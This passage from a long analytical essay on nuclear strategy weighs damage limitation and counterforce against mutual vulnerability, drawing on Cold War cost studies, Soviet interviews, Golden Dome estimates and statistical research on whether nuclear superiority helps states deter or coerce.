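Kent argued that one warhead for each Soviet silo was worth buying even if only 20% of the silos still held missiles when the warheads arrived. An Air Force general wanted two per silo, and supported this by claiming a kill probability of 0.9 instead of Kent's 0.6. Kent replied that a higher kill probability made the second warhead less useful. If the first warhead destroys 90% of silos, the second adds only nine percentage points, compared with 25 if the first destroys 50%.

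The study's famous cost ratios are less settled than people often assume. Each ratio below gives the dollars a defender must spend for every dollar the attacker spends.

| Source | Defender | Share of population surviving | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Damage Limiting*, January 1964 | United States | 62% | 1.6 |
| *Damage Limiting*, January 1964 | United States | 69% | 2.6 |
| *Damage Limiting*, January 1964 | United States | 75% | 4.3 |
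| *Summary Study*, September 1964 | United States | 70% | 0.8 |
| *Summary Study*, September 1964 | United States | 90% | 1.7 |
| *Summary Study*, September 1964 | Soviet Union | 70% | 3.2 |
| *Summary Study*, September 1964 | Soviet Union | 80% | 5.9 |
| Kent's memoir, 2008 | United States | 70% | About 2 |
| Kent's memoir, 2008 | United States | 90% | Probably 6 |

Kent says the published ratios of 0.8 and 1.7 were too low because they used the official exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar, and that McNamara saw corrected ones. But the *Summary Study* says it priced Soviet weapons in dollars, as if American manufacturers had built them, which is hard to reconcile with Kent's explanation. His higher figures may well be right, or he may have been remembering the January ratios or the ones for a Soviet defender.

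The assumptions changed greatly between January and September. The January figures in the table are based on a Soviet Union that has 250 missiles the United States can't target, on submarines or at unknown sites, and that puts each land-based missile at a separate aim point. The September study adds American antisubmarine forces facing fairly unsophisticated Soviet submarines. Its American ratios are also based on a Soviet strike launched after American missiles have hit Soviet silos.

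The conclusion printed in September was that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage "within reasonable costs". But Kent wrote in his memoir that, in the race as a whole, it was always cheaper at the margin to create damage than to limit it. A calculation in the study supports him, though for a Soviet defender. Each extra 1,000 pounds of American missile payload could carry five small warheads. Adding that payload on new submarine missiles would cost the United States about $7 million, while shooting down the warheads would cost the Soviet Union about $10 million.

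McNamara told Kent's team that this was a race the country would probably not win and should avoid. He added that if 70% of Americans survived, critics would point to the more than 60 million dead. He wanted a treaty limiting nationwide defences instead, and the superpowers signed one in 1972. The exact ratios are not very reliable, but in every version the cost of defence rises steeply as the defender tries to save more of its people.

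### Fewer warheads and fewer deaths

McNamara's figures showed that deaths fall much more slowly than the number of warheads. The *Summary Study* estimated Soviet deaths for much larger attacks on cities, assuming a full programme of fallout shelters and a 1970 population of 244 million.

| Megatons delivered on Soviet cities | Share of population killed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 24 million |
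| 325 | 20% | 49 million |
| 790 | 30% | 73 million |
| 1,625 | 40% | 98 million |
| About 5,500 | 50% | 122 million |

A defender that stopped 80% of a 1,625-megaton attack would save about 49 million people, but another 49 million would die. To cut deaths from the largest attack from 122 million to 24 million, it would have to stop more than 99% of that attack. Even that reduction is slightly smaller than the one in Kroenig's favourable case. The American curve differed because Americans were more concentrated in cities, but it also rose quickly. An attack with 1,000 megatons on American cities and 2,500 on military targets would have killed about 30% of the population even with shelters.

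Against a large arsenal, these figures support damage limitation much better as insurance than as a way to make a nuclear guarantee believable. A government still has to ask whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

### Russia and better accuracy

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2016) agree that disarming a superpower became impossible in the 1960s, because there were too many targets, guidance was poor and the fallout would have been enormous. But they think technology has since changed that.

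Lieber and Press made the strongest version of this claim in *The End of MAD* (2006), which used a simple model of a nuclear exchange. Russia's arsenal had shrunk badly since the Cold War, China was modernising its arsenal very slowly, and American weapons had kept improving. The paper concluded that the United States was close to being able to disarm both countries' long-range forces with a first strike.

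The model's most important assumption is that the strike would take Russia by surprise. In peacetime, Russian submarines might be in port and mobile missiles in their garrisons, where a few warheads could destroy many weapons. Lieber and Press had written that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail, and this limit came up again in their exchange with critics. The limit is important because a president is most likely to consider a first strike during a crisis, when Russia would have had time to move its forces.

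In *Open to question* (2006), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also challenged their account of Russia's decline. Regular tests suggested that missiles kept in silos for 25 years or more were still reliable, and only one of 15 flight tests of the new Topol-M missile had failed. Missiles that survived an attack would therefore probably work, though the tests don't show that they would survive.

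Lieber and Press have the better evidence on accuracy. According to a review of their 2017 article by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, they argue that about a quarter of American land-based missiles and virtually all submarine missiles would have missed a target as small and hard as a silo in 1985, but that none would today. They also argue that better accuracy removes the problem of fratricide.

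A new fuze accounts for some of the improvement in submarine weapons. Postol (2017) explains that a warhead that would overshoot a silo can now explode above it instead of hitting the ground beyond it. More warheads therefore destroy their targets even though the missiles are no more accurate.

Suppose an attacker fires two independent shots at each of 200 silos and 85% of its missiles work. If a quarter of the working warheads miss, about 26 silos survive on average. If none miss, an average of 4.5 silos still survive because of missile failures, and the chance that no silo survives is only 1%. If the attacker could detect most failures and fire replacements, and this cut the failure rate from 15% to 5%, an average of only half a silo would survive, and the chance that none survived would be about 61%.

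Lieber and Press are therefore right that hardened silos now offer much less protection than they once did. This does not mean that an attacker can avoid retaliation, because the calculation covers only 200 stationary targets and assumes the victim does not launch before they are hit.

### China's smaller force

A disarming strike looked more plausible against China, which had only about 200 operational warheads in 2020. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, a 2016 article in *International Security*, Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter examined whether the United States could remain able to destroy most of China's long-range force as China deployed more mobile missiles and improved its submarines. They advised against trying because they expected China's improvements to make damage limitation steadily harder. They also thought that even a successful effort would add little to deterrence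 and would increase pressure to escalate in a crisis.

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled an American first strike on China's nuclear forces in *Living with Uncertainty*, published in the same journal in 2020. How many Chinese weapons survive in such a model depends heavily on whether mobile missiles have dispersed and how well the attacker can find them. Wu argued that China had lacked an assured ability to retaliate and had relied instead on American leaders being unsure that a first strike would succeed.

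The 20-launcher example shows why that uncertainty might deter. A president who strikes first has a 47% chance of facing no retaliation and a 53% chance of losing at least one target, which could be a large city. For most stakes that is a terrible gamble, even though the expected number of surviving missiles is less than one. But China can't always rely on that uncertainty to deter, because a president who already expects a Chinese attack may prefer a 47% chance of escaping retaliation to waiting.

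Both articles describe a much smaller Chinese force than the one China is now building. The US government expects China to have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, and China has recently built more than 300 new missile silos. An attack that fired two independent shots at each of 300 silos would leave about 11 missiles on average, with almost no chance of destroying them all. It would not hit missiles on road-mobile launchers or submarines.

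### Homeland defence and Golden Dome

The United States designed its homeland missile defence for a small attack, above all from North Korea. It has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, which have hit their targets in just over half of intercept tests. If commanders fired four at each warhead, they could engage 11 warheads and would have no interceptors left for a twelfth. If each shot had a 55% chance of success and failures were independent, each of the 11 warheads would have about a 4% chance of getting through, and the chance of stopping all of them would be about 63%.

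In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, later named Golden Dome, meant to defend against major powers too. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and be working in about three years. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release decoys. That would deal with Kent's hardest problem, but interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so at any given moment most are too far from any one launch site to hit a missile fired from it.

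The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that orbital interceptors able to stop only one or two long-range missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated the same year that stopping a salvo of ten solid-fuel missiles like North Korea's newest type would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. Ten missiles launched together are much harder to stop than ten launched over several days, because satellites that have used their interceptors can't be replaced in time. The 1964 *Summary Study* plotted the cost per missile destroyed by a similar system, called BAMBI, against how long the Soviet launches lasted.

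On these estimates, Golden Dome is very unlikely to be able to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. The estimates are less informative about its value after an American first strike. If each of the 11 missiles left after an attack on 300 Chinese silos carried only one warhead, today's interceptors would be just enough to fire four at each warhead. In practice, mobile missiles, submarine-launched missiles and decoys would add targets, but a Chinese planner still has reason to consider the strike and the defence together.

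### How many warheads each policy needs

The two policies also call for different numbers of American warheads. The New START limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads expired in February 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* recommends a force that can deliver roughly 2,400 warheads in the near term. Under this proposal, the force would be able to restore deterrence, limit damage and impose unacceptable damage, possibly against more than one opponent.

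Damage limitation requires many warheads, as a rough calculation shows. In 2001 NRDC, an American environmental group, modelled an attack on Russia's nuclear forces that used between 1,124 and 1,289 warheads. Adding two warheads for each of 300 Chinese silos would bring the total above 1,700, with none held in reserve.

| Illustrative requirement | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Deliver 200 warheads on Russia and 200 on China, if half the force survives and 80% of survivors arrive | 1,000 |
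| Former New START limit | 1,550 |
| Attack Russia's nuclear forces as NRDC modelled it, plus 300 Chinese silos with two warheads each | 1,724 to 1,889 |
| Atlantic Council's proposed expansion | About 2,400 |

The first row applies roughly McNamara's standard to both opponents at once. Each new Chinese silo adds two warheads to the third row but none directly to the first. But the Russian figure is 25 years old, and with more accurate weapons, fewer warheads might now be enough.

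The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* argues that present US forces are enough, at least for now. It cites an analysis from President Obama's second term, which found that the United States could meet its main targeting objectives with about a third fewer deployed warheads than New START allowed. That would leave roughly 500 to spare for China. The paper adds that the United States could load extra warheads onto existing missiles in a crisis, though there might not be time, and that Russian and Chinese increases could cancel any advantage.

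Those 500 warheads would be enough to target 300 Chinese silos once, but not twice. One warhead per silo would leave about 58 missiles, and two would leave about 11. The second 300 warheads might save a great many American lives if war came, but the United States would still face retaliation. An advocate of 2,400 warheads who relies on damage limitation should defend them as a way to reduce deaths in a war.

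In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press, the two leading proponents of the view that counterforce has become more effective, suggest that the United States avoid a new arms competition by reconsidering its missions and planning principles, including its ban on deliberately targeting civilians. Threatening cities would require fewer warheads than attacking two growing arsenals, but it would commit the government to planning to kill civilians deliberately, which many people who want a smaller arsenal would also reject.

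## How damage-limiting forces change what the opponent does

A government that sees its retaliatory force in danger may fire sooner in a crisis, and over the years it can build more weapons or make them harder to destroy. The strike calculations mostly left out these responses and treated the opponent as a set of targets. Critics of damage limitation argue that the responses can cancel the safety it provides, or even leave both sides worse off.

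### When striking first looks safer

Suppose that a government fears a nuclear attack. If it strikes first, the retaliation will cost it L1. If it waits and the attack comes, it will lose L2. Let x be its estimate of the chance that the attack will come. Waiting then has an expected cost of xL2, so striking first looks better when

x > L1/L2

If a first strike would destroy none of the opponent's weapons, L1 equals L2 and the threshold is 1, so even a near-certain attack would not justify striking. The threshold falls as the strike destroys more weapons. In the table below, an American force can deliver 1,625 megatons on Soviet cities, and a Soviet first strike destroys a hypothetical share of that force. The death figures come from the Pentagon's 1964 estimates, in which the full attack would kill 98 million people, so L2 is 98 million in every row.

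| Share of the American force destroyed | Megatons that still arrive | Soviet deaths after striking first (L1) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,625 | 98 million | 100% |
| About half | 790 | 73 million | 74% |
| 80% | 325 | 49 million | 50% |
| 97% | 50 | 24 million | 24% |

If the American force were hidden at sea, Soviet leaders would still face the choice in the first row. Even in the last row, they would have to accept 24 million certain deaths to avoid a roughly one in four chance of 98 million. Most leaders would surely look for an alternative first.

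Each side's fear of attack can increase the other's, a problem that Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose that counterforce weapons give the United States a reason to strike first if it puts the chance of a Soviet attack above 25%, while the Soviet threshold is 75%. In a crisis each side puts the chance of attack at 10%, so neither has a reason to strike. Soviet leaders know that the United States has the lower threshold, so they put their missile crews on alert. American intelligence detects the alert, and the American estimate rises to 30%. The United States now has a reason to strike, even though the Soviet Union had none. If both thresholds had been 95%, the same alert would not have given the United States a reason to strike.

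The parts of Gray's programme affect the threshold differently. Shelters save lives whichever side fires first. If they cut both L1 and L2 from 120 million deaths to 20 million, the threshold does not change. Counterforce weapons mainly reduce L1, because they destroy the most weapons if they arrive before the opponent has fired. Interceptors reduce both, but L1 more, because they stop a larger share of a weakened retaliation than of a full attack.

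When a government faces a choice to "use them or lose them", firing its endangered missiles helps save its cities only if they destroy weapons that would have hit those cities. The most dangerous counterforce missile is therefore one that is also easy to destroy. The American MX carried ten warheads, so if two Soviet warheads could destroy an MX in its silo, an attacker could use two warheads to eliminate ten. Submarine missiles that threaten silos don't give the opponent this advantage, although they still lower their owner's threshold for attacking.

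### Launching on warning

A government that doubts its missiles could survive an attack can plan to launch them on warning. This removes much of the attacker's advantage from going first, which moves the attacker's threshold back towards 1. But it leaves leaders only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start the war. If a crisis brings a 1% chance of a convincing false alarm, and leaders would act on half of such alarms, the policy adds a 0.5% risk of general war. If general war means a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 50, as much as the ally in the earlier examples was worth to its defender.

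If an attack on command centres could quickly kill the only people able to order retaliation, the opponent also has a reason to let lower-ranking officers fire without their approval, or to automate the order. Either change makes retaliation more certain, but also makes it more likely that weapons are fired by mistake.

*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) describes how far the Soviet Union went in this direction. Hines, a former American army officer and government analyst, interviewed Soviet generals, planners and weapons designers in the early 1990s, and also used the interviews in a Pentagon study with two colleagues. In the 1960s, Soviet crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach its warhead. Retaliating after an attack looked hopeless, so the military planned to preempt, striking once it saw the United States preparing to attack.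 Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, did not want to repeat 1941, when Germany attacked by surprise.

By the mid-1970s, an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and the newest missiles could launch about a minute after the order. Launch on warning became the preferred plan. The political leadership renounced preemption around 1980, though the military apparently never gave it up completely. The threshold formula explains only part of this history, because Soviet planners worried about losing the means to strike back as well as about how many people would die.

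Command remained the weak point. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the country could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' institute put the figure at 10%.

One remedy was a set of command missiles in especially hard silos, which would fly into near space and transmit launch orders to the ordinary missiles below. Designers also worked on an automatic trigger called the Dead Hand. Leaders would unblock it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected the light, shock or radiation of a nuclear attack, it would fire the command missiles even if everyone in charge was dead. Two of Hines's sources said this trigger went into service. Two others said the military rejected it or stopped the work, and one of them said it had seemed too dangerous and unreliable.

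Design of the command missiles began in the mid-1960s, so Carter's 1980 directive, which targeted Soviet command, cannot have started this work. But the Soviet officials took the directive as a plan for a surprise strike on their leaders, which would have given them another reason to keep such a system.

### What Soviet officials feared

Nearly all the officials told Hines they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They cited accurate multiple-warhead missiles, the new American missiles in Europe that left little warning time, and Washington's refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

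They also cited the design of American silos. In the mid-1960s, Soviet engineers set off conventional explosives near full-scale silos at Semipalatinsk, a test site in Kazakhstan, and concluded that a nuclear explosion on the ground within about a kilometre of a silo would very probably disable the missile inside. Satellite photographs then showed American silos with fairly little overhead cover, close together and near their control centres. The General Staff decided that nobody who meant to wait for an attack would build them that way. American planners counted a silo as destroyed only if the damage was permanent and visible from a satellite, so they may simply have thought their silos were safer than Soviet planners did.

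A leader's threshold depends as much on how the leader judges the nuclear balance as on the weapons themselves. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, used archives and interviews from both countries and found that their leaders' understanding of the balance was inconsistent, asymmetric and subjective.

Interviews given years after the events can be unreliable. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party adviser on defence industry, listed the MX as a threat from the 1960s. When Hines objected that the programme began in the 1970s, Kataev insisted that Soviet intelligence had reported the name, possibly as early as 1963. Still, the Soviet fear of an American first strike had some basis. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that the American war plan consistently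 included an option to strike first if there was unequivocal warning of a Soviet attack. Each side kept such an option partly because it feared the other side's option.

None of this made Soviet leaders eager to strike first. In a 1972 exercise, officers told Leonid Brezhnev that a simulated American strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to press a button to retaliate. His hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked Grechko to confirm that it was only an exercise.

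Brendan Green and Austin Long argued in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (*Security Studies*, 2017) that Moscow worried about American counterforce in the late Cold War and did not take its own ability to retaliate for granted. If they are right, Jervis underestimated how much superiority could matter to the side that lacked it. But a Soviet government that doubted it could retaliate was also more likely to launch on a false warning, so their finding gives some support to both camps.

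### The scare of 1983

In November 1983, NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, to rehearse its procedures for using nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise might be the start of a real attack. The Warsaw Pact already had an intelligence programme, RYaN, to look for signs of one. According to Business Insider, an official American review found that Soviet leaders based their view of the strategic balance partly on a KGB computer program, and that the United States missed nearly every sign that they were serious about preempting.

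Historians disagree about how close this came to war. War on the Rocks (2021) argues that the alarming version relies heavily on Gordievsky and on Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, while other sources suggest something very different. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, treats the near-war as a myth. The National Security Archive (2018) finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but it cites Soviet sources on units at round-the-clock readiness and on suspended flights, and concludes that the risk of war through miscalculation had risen. Similarly, one of the former Soviet officials quoted by The Black Vault thought that between 1970 and 1987 each side had badly misread the other, which made accidental strikes more likely, but that war was never imminent.

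The middle position seems best supported. It is enough to make the scare serious, since even a one in a thousand chance of a war that killed 120 million Americans is an expected loss of 120,000 lives. The episode is weaker evidence against counterforce in particular, because Soviet leaders were reacting at once to new missiles in Europe, a hostile American president and their own poor intelligence, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

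### Why the gain may disappear

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and expects 20% of them to survive an American first strike. If more accurate American weapons cut that share to 10%, the rival can build more warheads or protect the ones it has.

| Invented example | Warheads the rival owns | Warheads that survive an American first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 40 |
| American weapons improve | 200 | 20 |
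| The rival then doubles its force | 400 | 40 |
| The rival instead hides half of its original force | 200 | 110 |

If the rival doubles its force, the United States has paid for better weapons but still faces 40 warheads after striking first, and it faces 400 instead of 200 if the rival strikes first. Crises also become less stable, because an American first strike now removes a larger share of the danger. If the rival instead hides half its force, the United States is even less able to limit damage than it was at the start, but it is also less tempted to strike first. Americans should therefore much prefer a rival that builds submarines to one that builds more silos.

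The gain can last if the rival can't afford to respond, and if a response takes ten years, the United States is somewhat safer in the meantime. But a government that counts the 20 warheads removed as a permanent benefit is mistaken.

The Soviet Union's responses to American technology fit this account better than the growth of its arsenal does. Hines found that Soviet engineers mostly reacted to American advances in quality. They quickly copied multiple warheads and later developed mobile missiles. They also strengthened their silos. In the 1960s the silos could withstand only about 28 pounds per square inch, but one of the officials put the later figure at about 700 (50 kilograms per square centimetre).

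The number of Soviet missiles grew mainly for domestic reasons. Factory managers wanted steady production, and Brezhnev disliked disappointing any of them. At one point the country was developing 12 intercontinental missiles. When the Defence Council had to choose between two new missiles in 1969, it ordered both. Hines concludes that if the United States had cut back its programmes, the Soviet Union would probably have kept building in the hope of gaining superiority. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the related study, was not persuaded that industry had mattered so much, according to Burr and Savranskaya.

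The process also worked in reverse. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how the Soviet buildup of the 1970s made Americans feel vulnerable, and how the United States launched its own massive buildup largely in response. As the title suggests, Podvig thinks the fear was unfounded.

Russia's newer weapons suggest that it still worries about its ability to retaliate. In *Red Glare*, Long (2018) asks why a country with more than 1,500 deployed strategic warheads would want a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He explains it partly by the memory of the Second World War. Both weapons would also avoid interceptors built to stop ballistic missiles, which makes them an expensive but understandable precaution against American defences.

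### China's buildup and the end of New START

China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and is projected to have 1,000 by 2030, and possibly 1,500 by 2035. It may be reacting to American counterforce and missile defence. Alternatively, it may want the standing of a great nuclear power, or cover for a conventional war over Taiwan, in which case it would have built the weapons even without those American forces. According to the Atlantic Council, China wants to make its force more survivable, counter American advantages and gain more control over how a nuclear conflict escalates.

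China's 300 or so new silos are ambiguous evidence of whether it wants only to be able to retaliate. They are fixed targets, which makes them an odd choice for a country that only wants its missiles to survive. But attacking each silo with two warheads would use up about 600 American warheads, and silos also suit a country that plans to launch on warning. China's work to make its forces quicker to launch fits that plan. Its interest in more flexible nuclear options, however, goes beyond what simple retaliation requires.

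The timing does not fit well with the explanation that China was reacting to American forces. American weapons had become much more accurate by the mid-2000s, and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, yet China's force stayed small for well over a decade afterwards. China may have needed that long to find the money and develop the missiles, or a new leadership may have had different aims. Golden Dome, at least, cannot have caused the silos, because China began building them years before President Trump announced it.

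Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited American or Russian nuclear forces. The treaty limited warheads, capped each side's deployed missiles and bombers at 700, and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Without that information, each government has to plan against its own estimate of what the other might deploy, and cautious planners tend to estimate high. China was never a party, so Russia will also see any American increase meant to counter China as a threat.

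### The case for competing anyway

Gray did not think American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint, and the interviews largely support his view on the number of missiles. Soviet strategists thought the balance was truly stable only when one side was clearly superior, and they wanted the Soviet Union to be that side.

Accepting vulnerability also had dangers. In the 1980s the General Staff hoped its SS-20 missiles, which could reach all of Western Europe, would deter NATO from using nuclear weapons first and let the Warsaw Pact win with conventional forces. It thought its armies might reach the English Channel without setting off a massive nuclear war. General Gelii Batenin implied to Hines that the SS-20 had increased some officers' appetite for war. If Batenin was right, letting the other side get ahead can be dangerous even when both can retaliate.

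Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, turned such observations into a general theory of why leaders kept competing when Jervis thought they had no need to. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* sums up Green's answer as "nuclear competition pays". He thinks stalemate is more fragile than Jervis believed, so a state that stops competing may lose its ability to retaliate. Competing can also strengthen deterrence, gain leverage in crises, reassure allies and strain a rival's resources. Soviet silos are an example of that strain. In 1966 a deputy defence minister complained that the money for protecting them would pay for 72 more missile launchers. The leadership chose protection, so at least some of the money went to protecting silos instead of adding launchers.

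Because stalemate is fragile, a state has good reason to protect its own missiles, submarines and communications, but less reason to threaten its opponent's. NATO could also have answered the Soviet plan to reach the Channel by strengthening its conventional forces, which would not have given either side a reason to fire first. To justify counterforce, Green's side must also argue that pressure on an opponent's nuclear forces brings restraint or concessions.

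The evidence on how damage-limiting forces change an opponent's behavior is mixed. The best example of a benefit is the 1987 treaty in which the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20 and the United States gave up the missiles it had sent to Europe in response. Moscow might well have kept the SS-20 if NATO had deployed nothing. But those American missiles were also among the weapons that frightened Soviet leaders in 1983, so they contributed to several dangerous years before the treaty.

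START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, also favoured the United States. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington used the idea of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance, and that its view triumphed over Moscow's in the treaty. But by 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing for reasons that had little to do with missile accuracy. The evidence that Reagan's missile-defence programme helped is weaker. Using Soviet documents, Podvig (2017) found in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that the programme seriously concerned Moscow but was not decisive in advancing arms control.

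Pressure from a buildup would also work slowly today. The Atlantic Council notes that the United States cannot field delivery systems beyond those already planned until the mid to late 2030s. It recommends seeking arms control now because a buildup offers no bargaining leverage in the near term.

An opponent's spending on protecting its weapons is better evidence for deciding between the two views than the total number of weapons it has. A large arsenal may reflect fear, ambition or the political influence of factory managers, but a government has little reason to pay for mobile launchers and deep silos unless it fears an attack on its weapons. By that measure, the Soviet Union was reacting to American counterforce. Records of why Soviet leaders made particular decisions would help most, but Hines could not get useful access to the defence archives for the years after 1960.

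China may provide a better test. If it mainly fears for its ability to retaliate, it should concentrate on submarines, mobile missiles and early warning, and slow down once it is confident that enough weapons would survive. If it wants to coerce its neighbours, it should keep adding regional weapons after that point. Holding American deployed warheads at 1,550 has not kept China's arsenal small since 2020. The effect of fuller restraint is unknown, because the United States kept improving its missile defences and the accuracy of its weapons over the same period.

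## What crises and statistics show about nuclear superiority and denial

Damage-limiting forces are expensive and can make an opponent quicker to fire, so the case for them depends heavily on whether states that have them deter better than states that can only punish. Political scientists have studied this using statistics on past confrontations. In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two such studies that seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

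### Crises and coercive threats

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He divided them into 26 pairs of opponents and looked at each pair from both sides, for 52 observations. The side with more warheads won in 14 of the 26 pairs (54%), and the side with fewer won in 5 (19%). The link between having more warheads and winning held when he controlled for other factors, such as conventional strength.

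The sample is smaller than it looks because counting each pair twice adds little information, and because one crisis over Berlin can produce separate pairs for the United States, Britain and France against the Soviet Union. If another researcher judged that the weaker side had won three of the pairs credited to the stronger, the win rates would be 42% for the stronger side and 31% for the weaker.

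Large arsenals are also usually harder to destroy, so the figures may partly reflect survivability. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev took up Kroenig's question in *Survivability not Superiority* and, as the title indicates, preferred that explanation. Jervis could easily accept this explanation because his theory applies only when both sides can retaliate.

In the second study, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann examined whether nuclear weapons help with compellence, which means making an opponent change what it is already doing. They checked whether the target gave in to each of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. They concluded that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for compellence.

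*Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) puts the success rate of coercive threats at 20% for nuclear-armed states and 32% for others. Nuclear-armed states did no better when their target had no nuclear weapons, succeeding 16% of the time. Kyle Beardsley, reviewing the book in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), points out that failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. That is fair, but the raw figures make a large advantage unlikely. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 10 times in 51 and the others about 51 times in 159, which is compatible with anything from almost no difference to a disadvantage of about 25 percentage points for nuclear-armed states.

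His other two objections are more damaging. First, ambitious states and states with dangerous enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons, and they might have failed even more often without the weapons. Second, a state with more leverage may demand more. By this measure, a state that demands a whole province and gets half has failed, while a weaker state that asks for a fishing agreement and gets it has succeeded.

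Most of the argument between Jervis and Gray is about deterrence, and Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear deterrence mostly works. But Gray also wanted forces that could compel the Soviet Union to recall armies that were already winning, and their finding on compellence counts against that part of his case. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, offers Gray some support by arguing that a nuclear threat is most believable when the stakes are very high and the demand is to restore the status quo, such as handing back territory just seized. Only 19 of the 210 cases involved an explicit nuclear threat, so there is very little evidence about this narrower category.

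### Forces on the spot

In work published in 1988, the American political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 cases of extended deterrence, going back to 1885. In each, one state openly threatened another and a third, the defender, tried to protect the target. They distinguished forces already on the spot, forces that each side could bring up fairly quickly and the resources each had for a long war. Deterrence worked more often when the first two favoured the defender. Long-term strength and whether the defender had nuclear weapons mattered much less.

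This result is the best statistical support for denial, but only for denial by ordinary armies. Tanks near a border lower p, which fits Glaser's case for conventional denial. The result provides no evidence for interceptors or for missiles aimed at silos. Most of the cases also did not involve nuclear weapons, so the finding that nuclear weapons made little difference is based on a small part of the sample.

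Two other political scientists, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, reviewed an earlier version of the list and accepted only about ten of its 54 cases as real attempts to deter an attack on another state. In many of the rest, they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack or that the supposed defender had tried to stop it. Because specialists disagree about roughly four-fifths of these cases, percentages based on them should be treated with caution.

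Oddly, the earlier version also found that deterrence failed more often when the defender had a formal alliance with the target. James Fearon, also a political scientist, offered a convincing explanation. Alliances are public, so challengers who would be deterred by one usually don't make a threat in the first place. Those who threaten an ally anyway tend to be determined, which makes them hard to stop.

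### Confrontations that never happened

In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023), Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin found that superiority is associated with victory in nuclear crises when the two arsenals are of similar size, but gives no advantage when one is far larger. They used records from the International Crisis Behaviour project, according to LSE's account of the study.

They argue that a state with a vastly inferior arsenal risks annihilation in a nuclear war, so it will normally give way before a crisis begins. It resists only if giving way would threaten its existence too. The crises that do occur are therefore the ones in which the weaker side is most determined. The invented example below shows how much this can distort a success rate.

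| Invented example | Far larger arsenal | Slightly larger arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Demands made | 100 | 100 |
| Demands the opponent grants quietly | 80 | 20 |
| Demands that lead to a crisis | 20 | 80 |
| Crises the superior side wins | 5 (25%) | 44 (55%) |
| Demands granted in the end | 85 | 64 |

The state with the far larger arsenal loses most of its crises, yet it may get its way more often overall because other states quietly concede without a crisis. If that explanation is right, the study is weaker evidence against nuclear superiority than its title suggests. But quiet concessions leave few traces, and nobody has counted them.

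Kyungwon Suh's *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tests whether superior states face fewer challenges in the first place, by looking at when crises begin between nuclear-armed states instead of who wins them. It found little evidence that superiority protects a state from crises initiated by its opponent, and the result held with various measures of the nuclear balance. This counts against Kroenig and Green more directly than the figures on compellence do, because the purpose of deterrence is to discourage challenges.

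Suh's result has weaknesses too. Few states have nuclear weapons and they rarely start crises with each other, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. A superior state may also take on commitments that invite challenges. Gavin thinks there would probably have been no Berlin crisis around 1960 without nuclear weapons and the guarantee they made possible. If superiority encourages a state to make more guarantees, it could strengthen each one without reducing the total number of crises.

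### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they count different events. Sechser and Fuhrmann include only events that involved a demand. The crisis project counts events in which leaders believed that they faced a serious threat, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. It therefore includes the scare over NATO's 1983 exercise, even though neither side had demanded anything.

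They also have to measure the balance, usually by counting warheads. In 1962 the United States had about eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. McNamara later counted only strategic warheads and put the ratio at about 5,000 to 300, or nearly 17 to 1. Logan notes that statistical work on superiority has produced conflicting results. He also found that leaders understood the balance inconsistently, which suggests that better counting would not fully solve the problem, because a ratio can affect a leader's decision only if the leader knows it and thinks it matters.

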